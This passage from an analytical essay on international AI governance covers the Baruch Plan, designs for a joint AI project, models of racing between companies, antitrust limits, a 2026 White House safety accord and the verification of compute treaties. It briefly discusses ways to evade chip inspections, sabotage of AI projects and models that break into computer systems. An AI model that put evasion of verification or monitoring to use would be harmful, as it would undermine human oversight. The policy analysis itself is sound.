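| Next | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Destroy all existing bombs within three months |
| Later | The authority receives the remaining technical secrets | Each country passes its own laws against violations |

Under the sequence the Americans proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviets also expected to lose votes in the new authority, since most of the other members were friendly to the Americans. Stalin had already made the bomb his highest priority, and many historians doubt that any offer would have changed his mind. The sequence the Soviets proposed was just as unattractive to the Americans, who would have had to destroy their bombs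 before anyone could check what was happening in the Soviet Union.

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side had to bear the early risk. Suppose opening up to inspection would do the Soviet Union 4 units of harm, whatever happened next, and American disarmament would bring it 10 units of benefit. It should open up first only if it thinks the Americans are at least 40 per cent likely to keep their promise. If the two countries split the exchange into five equal steps, the threshold stays at 40 per cent, but the Soviet Union risks only 0.8 units at a time and learns something about American intentions at each step. But inspection is hard to divide into equal steps, because foreign inspectors can't forget where a country's factories are once they have seen them.

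The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan for international control of atomic energy on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the talks broke down in 1948. Two years of negotiation had not slowed either side's weapons program. The American stockpile grew from about 9 bombs to about 50 during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

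Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this period in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), looking for lessons about AI. They found that a radical plan for international control can win broad support when people fear a technology enough, but some of that support is weak or cynical. Secrecy probably made cooperation harder. Technical experts had real influence, though they needed political skill to use it. They conclude that policymakers mostly improvised instead of following a clear strategy.

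In some ways, nuclear weapons in 1946 were an easier case than AI. One country was four years ahead and bomb fuel was scarce, whereas the leading AI developers are almost level and the leading Chinese models are months behind. But the Soviet Union had an unusually strong reason to refuse an agreement, because a rival had already built and used the weapon it was being asked to forgo. An AI treaty signed early enough would ask countries to forgo something nobody has yet.

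### Who would join, and who would control the result

Supporters of a joint AI project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. A close copy would therefore give every result to rivals and careless developers without requiring any of them to stop. Publishing everything would be reasonable for research with few dangerous uses. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues consider a joint project that would do only safety research. They warn that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, and that those companies might not give the project access to their models.

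Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else, guard the work closely, and share the benefits. The consortium resembles the Baruch Plan's authority and, like it, doesn't work if a capable country refuses to join.

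MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a more commercial precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, founded in August 1964, was an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Other countries accepted this because the United States had the rockets and the technology, and because joining gave them a share of a satellite system much sooner than they could have built their own. The founders first signed interim agreements and left the permanent terms for later. Those terms took effect in 1973 and capped any member's votes at 40 per cent.

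Intelsat launched its first satellite eight months after it was founded, whereas ITER took 22 years to get from an idea to a treaty in force. The comparison slightly overstates Intelsat's speed, because Comsat had already ordered the satellite. Still, starting with a few willing countries and a temporary agreement is an obvious way to limit how many parties must agree. The drawback is that important countries may stay out. The Soviet Union didn't join in those years and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Competing AGI projects might do harm in a way that competing satellite networks did not.

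Haydn Belfield proposed in 2025 that a partnership of American and allied governments and companies carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, this import ban would deny countries that stay out something they need. The ban would put less pressure on a country that makes its own advanced chips, as China is trying to do.

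The United States could also act alone. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One government could start such a project quickly and give it a single chain of command. However, the commission proposed the programme to win a race, so the programme would be judged by its speed.

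| Design | Who joins | Who controls the result | What outsiders may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Any willing countries | Member states, which publish it | Carry on, and use the results |
| MAGIC | As many countries as possible | The consortium | No advanced AI development |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and partners | Members, by investment | Depends on the agreement |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | The partners | Buy advanced chips only if their regulation is certified |
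| US government project | The United States | The US government | Carry on |

A project lengthens W only if it stops people who would otherwise have continued, so the last column matters more than the first. A laboratory with fifty member states but no rules for outsiders doesn't delay a careless outside developer, and may help one.

### What merging would do to the speed of development

Gan's model of competing AI companies gives a rough idea of how much time a merger could buy. The previous section described the case of three companies. The results change a good deal with the number of companies:

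| Companies | Computing used to improve AI | Months from AI that automates programming to AI that beats human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 | 81% |

In the first row, the earlier formula, Nr + κ(N − 1)π, reduces to the discount rate, r. Gan assumes here that adding companies doesn't change the total danger unless they also speed up. If every company adds danger of its own, each may slow down a little as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises.

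Going from three companies to one adds 51 months. The programme in the earlier worked example needed seven years, and if all 51 months counted towards W, it would have just enough time (4 + 4.25 − 1 = 7.25 years). But the merged company's choice of 69 months assumes that it cares only about its own survival and profits and has no competitors anywhere. If its owners refused to accept more than a year's delay, Gan puts the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe at 47 per cent, and the programme in the example would be three years late.

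The model also leaves out foreign rivals. If the American companies merged and a Chinese project was about as advanced, there would be two competitors, and the second row would be a better guide than the first. A national merger would therefore slow things down much less than a worldwide one.

A merged project wouldn't have to slow down at all. Suppose three equal companies pool their chips for one training run. At the earlier estimate that the cost of reaching a given level falls 3.5-fold a year, tripling the computing is worth

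ln 3 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.88 years

or ten to eleven months of progress. The managers could spend those months on safety and stay as far ahead of China as they were before. They could also use them to go faster. The calculation ignores everything except computing, and large organisations rarely merge without some loss, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

### Arguments over a single project

Supporters of a single project have good reasons besides speed. Its managers could pause without asking whether a domestic competitor would do the same. They could give every safety researcher access to the most advanced model, and move staff between teams without worrying about trade secrets. They would also have one set of parameters to protect instead of several.

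Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the case for a single Western project for Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that merging would reduce racing between Western companies, but think it might make the race with China worse, since a national project looks more like a bid for military dominance than several companies selling chatbots do. They are also unsure whether merging would improve security, because a government-backed project could afford much better protection but foreign intelligence agencies would try harder to break in.

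Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Merging the companies into one project would greatly reduce the risk if the project could cut the chance to 5 per cent, but would slightly increase it if attackers concentrated on the project and raised the chance to 30 per cent. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

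Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. While several companies have similar AI, each limits what the others can do, and customers, employees and governments can turn to a competitor. A single project would give its controllers the most capable AI in the West, and nobody could match it. The members of an international project could check one another, provided no single member could take it over. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would probably be a mistake. They would rather spend effort on making either arrangement, one project or several, go well than on bringing about a merger that might turn out badly.

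A single project might not be careful even without competitors, because it would face other pressures to hurry. Everyone who wanted AI's benefits sooner could lobby the same organisation, and its political supporters would want results before the next election. NASA had no domestic competitor for crewed spaceflight in January 1986, when engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather might damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters. Managers trying to keep to an ambitious flight schedule launched anyway, and seven astronauts died.

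Outsiders might also respond with force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominant AI would try to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They think a Manhattan Project for AI would be impossible to keep secret and would provoke such sabotage. The threat could prevent a race or start a war, depending on whether each side can tell what the other is doing. An international agreement would also require each side to be able to tell this.

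The case for merging is strongest if all the main rivals join and the members agree in advance when the project would stop. Both conditions must be met before the merger, because a project that already has the world's best AI has little reason to accept limits. A failed merger is also hard to reverse once the staff, chips and models are in one place.

### What the law lets companies agree

American companies could slow down together without merging, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without considering its benefits. An agreement to delay new AI models looks a lot like such a deal. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

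Two older cases show why good motives may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that their cooperation on pollution controls was really an agreement not to compete in developing the equipment. The companies settled. A pause in AI would delay a dangerous technology, not a protective one as the carmakers allegedly did, but the same law covers both. The second case involved a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept a defence based on the idea that "competition itself is unreasonable".

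Antitrust law leaves more room for joint safety research and shared standards. Gan points to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. A standard for testing models would probably fit the Act better than a schedule for releasing them. Even public promises can create legal risk. A chief executive who says "we will wait as long as you do" offers the reassurance that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need, but a cautious lawyer would advise against saying it.

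Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement to pause, but a fairly small one to a pause that the government wants. Companies aren't conspiring when they obey a legal limit on how fast they develop a technology, and Congress can exempt their agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic.

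There are also reasons to keep the law strict. A few companies that are allowed to agree on safety could use their meetings to keep out smaller competitors or hold back products that threaten their profits, and, as the carmakers' case shows, customers may not be able to tell that this is happening.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent agreement between AI companies so far came from a meeting on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord isn't limited to AI that is smarter than people, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

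Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and release the most advanced models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into computer systems.
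2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg drafted the text and circulated it before the White House lunch where the other signatories accepted it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Amazon's missing signature matters for a safety standard because its Ergo model was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, and a company can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

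*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It doesn't seem to be binding in any other way. In the text that Gan quotes, the companies are "committed to doing this", and over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The text contains no penalties and, as Stan notes, no timetable. American regulators can sometimes punish a company for deceiving the public about its own practices, but it would be hard to catch a company breaking a promise this general.

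Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model parameters from theft was 17 per cent. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly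 on security, but outsiders had no way to check.

The accord could still make AI safer. Outside auditors may find faults that a company's own staff missed, and a board committee that has read a warning can't easily claim ignorance later. Gan suggests that companies would offset part of the benefit by going faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the three companies kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But each company would respond by raising the share of its computing used for research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent.

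The accord adds nothing to W in the timing condition because it doesn't limit speed. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audits, which is a missed opportunity. If competitors saw the audits, that could shorten the lag that makes it tempting to speed up secretly in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Can anyone check an agreement?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests well enough.

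Seismologists estimate an explosion's size from the earthquake waves it causes, but the same explosion produces stronger waves in some rock than in other rock. If Y is the yield in kilotons, formulas that seismologists fitted to the two countries' test sites give a magnitude of about

4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan
3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y in Nevada

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore register a magnitude of about 6.1, which would take more than 450 kilotons to produce in Nevada. American officials allowed for the difference in rock, but for years they allowed too little, so some legal tests looked like violations. The measurements were sound, but nobody could interpret them with confidence without knowing the rock.

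In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions from close by. The first was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans preferred to use a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. Teams from each country lived and worked at the other's test site, which had been among the most secret places in either country. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December.

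Scientists had prepared the way in 1986, when an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers near the Soviet site. The private arrangement bound neither government, but it showed that Soviet officials would let foreign scientists in.

The experiment suggests that two governments could begin with AI by testing a method on one training run each, before either had promised to limit anything. They would learn whether it worked and whether it revealed secrets they wanted to keep. A failed trial would do little harm, but a method that failed after a treaty took effect could wreck the treaty.

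An AI inspector would probably measure computing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training. The developer would later hand over an account of the training run, and inspectors would check that the saved records matched it. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly used 5 per cent of a data centre's chips for a forbidden run, and inspectors picked 60 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

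1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 per cent

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. International nuclear inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq declared, but they discovered its large secret programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, even though some of it was at a site they had been visiting. Inspectors could also miss many AI chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the $3 billion of chips that smugglers brought through Malaysia would amount to 100,000 chips, more than the estimated capacity of the huge Horinger data centre. A developer who spread them over many small buildings would be much harder to find than one with a single large site that satellites can photograph.

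Better algorithms make an agreement harder to enforce every year. Suppose a forbidden model needs 100,000 chips today, and the computing required halves every nine months, as it once did for image recognition. The same model would need about 6,250 chips in three years and about 390 in six. An agreement with a fixed limit would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to prevent. If negotiators kept lowering the limit, inspectors would eventually have to visit ordinary companies and universities. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, proposed a draft treaty that would require owners to register any group of more than 16 leading chips.

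Counting chips, like reading a seismometer, also gives inspectors incomplete information. Even if they know how much computing a training run used, they can't tell how capable the model will be without knowing how good the developer's methods are, and developers guard those methods closely.

Several imperfect checks could together catch most violations of an agreement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could work largely independently, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for whistleblowers. If each had only a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it about 98 per cent of the time. If a government disabled three of them by tampering with equipment they shared, the other three would still catch it about 88 per cent of the time.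 But some of these tools do not exist yet, and nobody has seriously tried to defeat others, so Baker and colleagues call for much more research first.

Research on how to verify a treaty is an unusually good use of a funder's money. It doesn't need anyone's consent, it would give careless developers very little help, and without it a willing government can't reassure an unwilling one. It might also take years, which is a reason to start before a treaty exists.

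### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The principle was important but easy to accept, because neither country wanted to give AI that decision. They did not agree on a way to verify that either country was following it.

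The two governments then took different positions on international institutions. In February 2025 China signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris and the United States did not. In July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A joint project on the scale of MAGIC would require the United States to reverse that position.

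The leaders have kept in contact, and Xi was in Washington for a state dinner in September 2026. Stan reports that the idea for the White House Accord came from a conversation there between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. The accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones, so it gives Beijing no promise that it could match or check.

The November restrictions on China's access to American chips and models could help or hurt an agreement. The United States could offer to ease them in return for inspections, and if they reduce smuggling, inspectors would have fewer chips to look for. But they also make it easier for Chinese officials to believe that American talk of safety is a way to keep China behind, much as Soviet officials believed about the Baruch Plan. China will also have less reason to accept the offer as it learns to make more of its own chips.

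Even willing governments take time to reach an agreement. Talks on how to verify the nuclear test limit began in November 1987, and the rules came into force in December 1990, even though the negotiators already had a signed treaty and only one quantity to measure. If an AI agreement also took three years, and the first careless developer were four years away, as in the worked example, the agreement would take effect only a year before that developer arrived. The programme in that example would then need every capable developer to hold back for more than four years.
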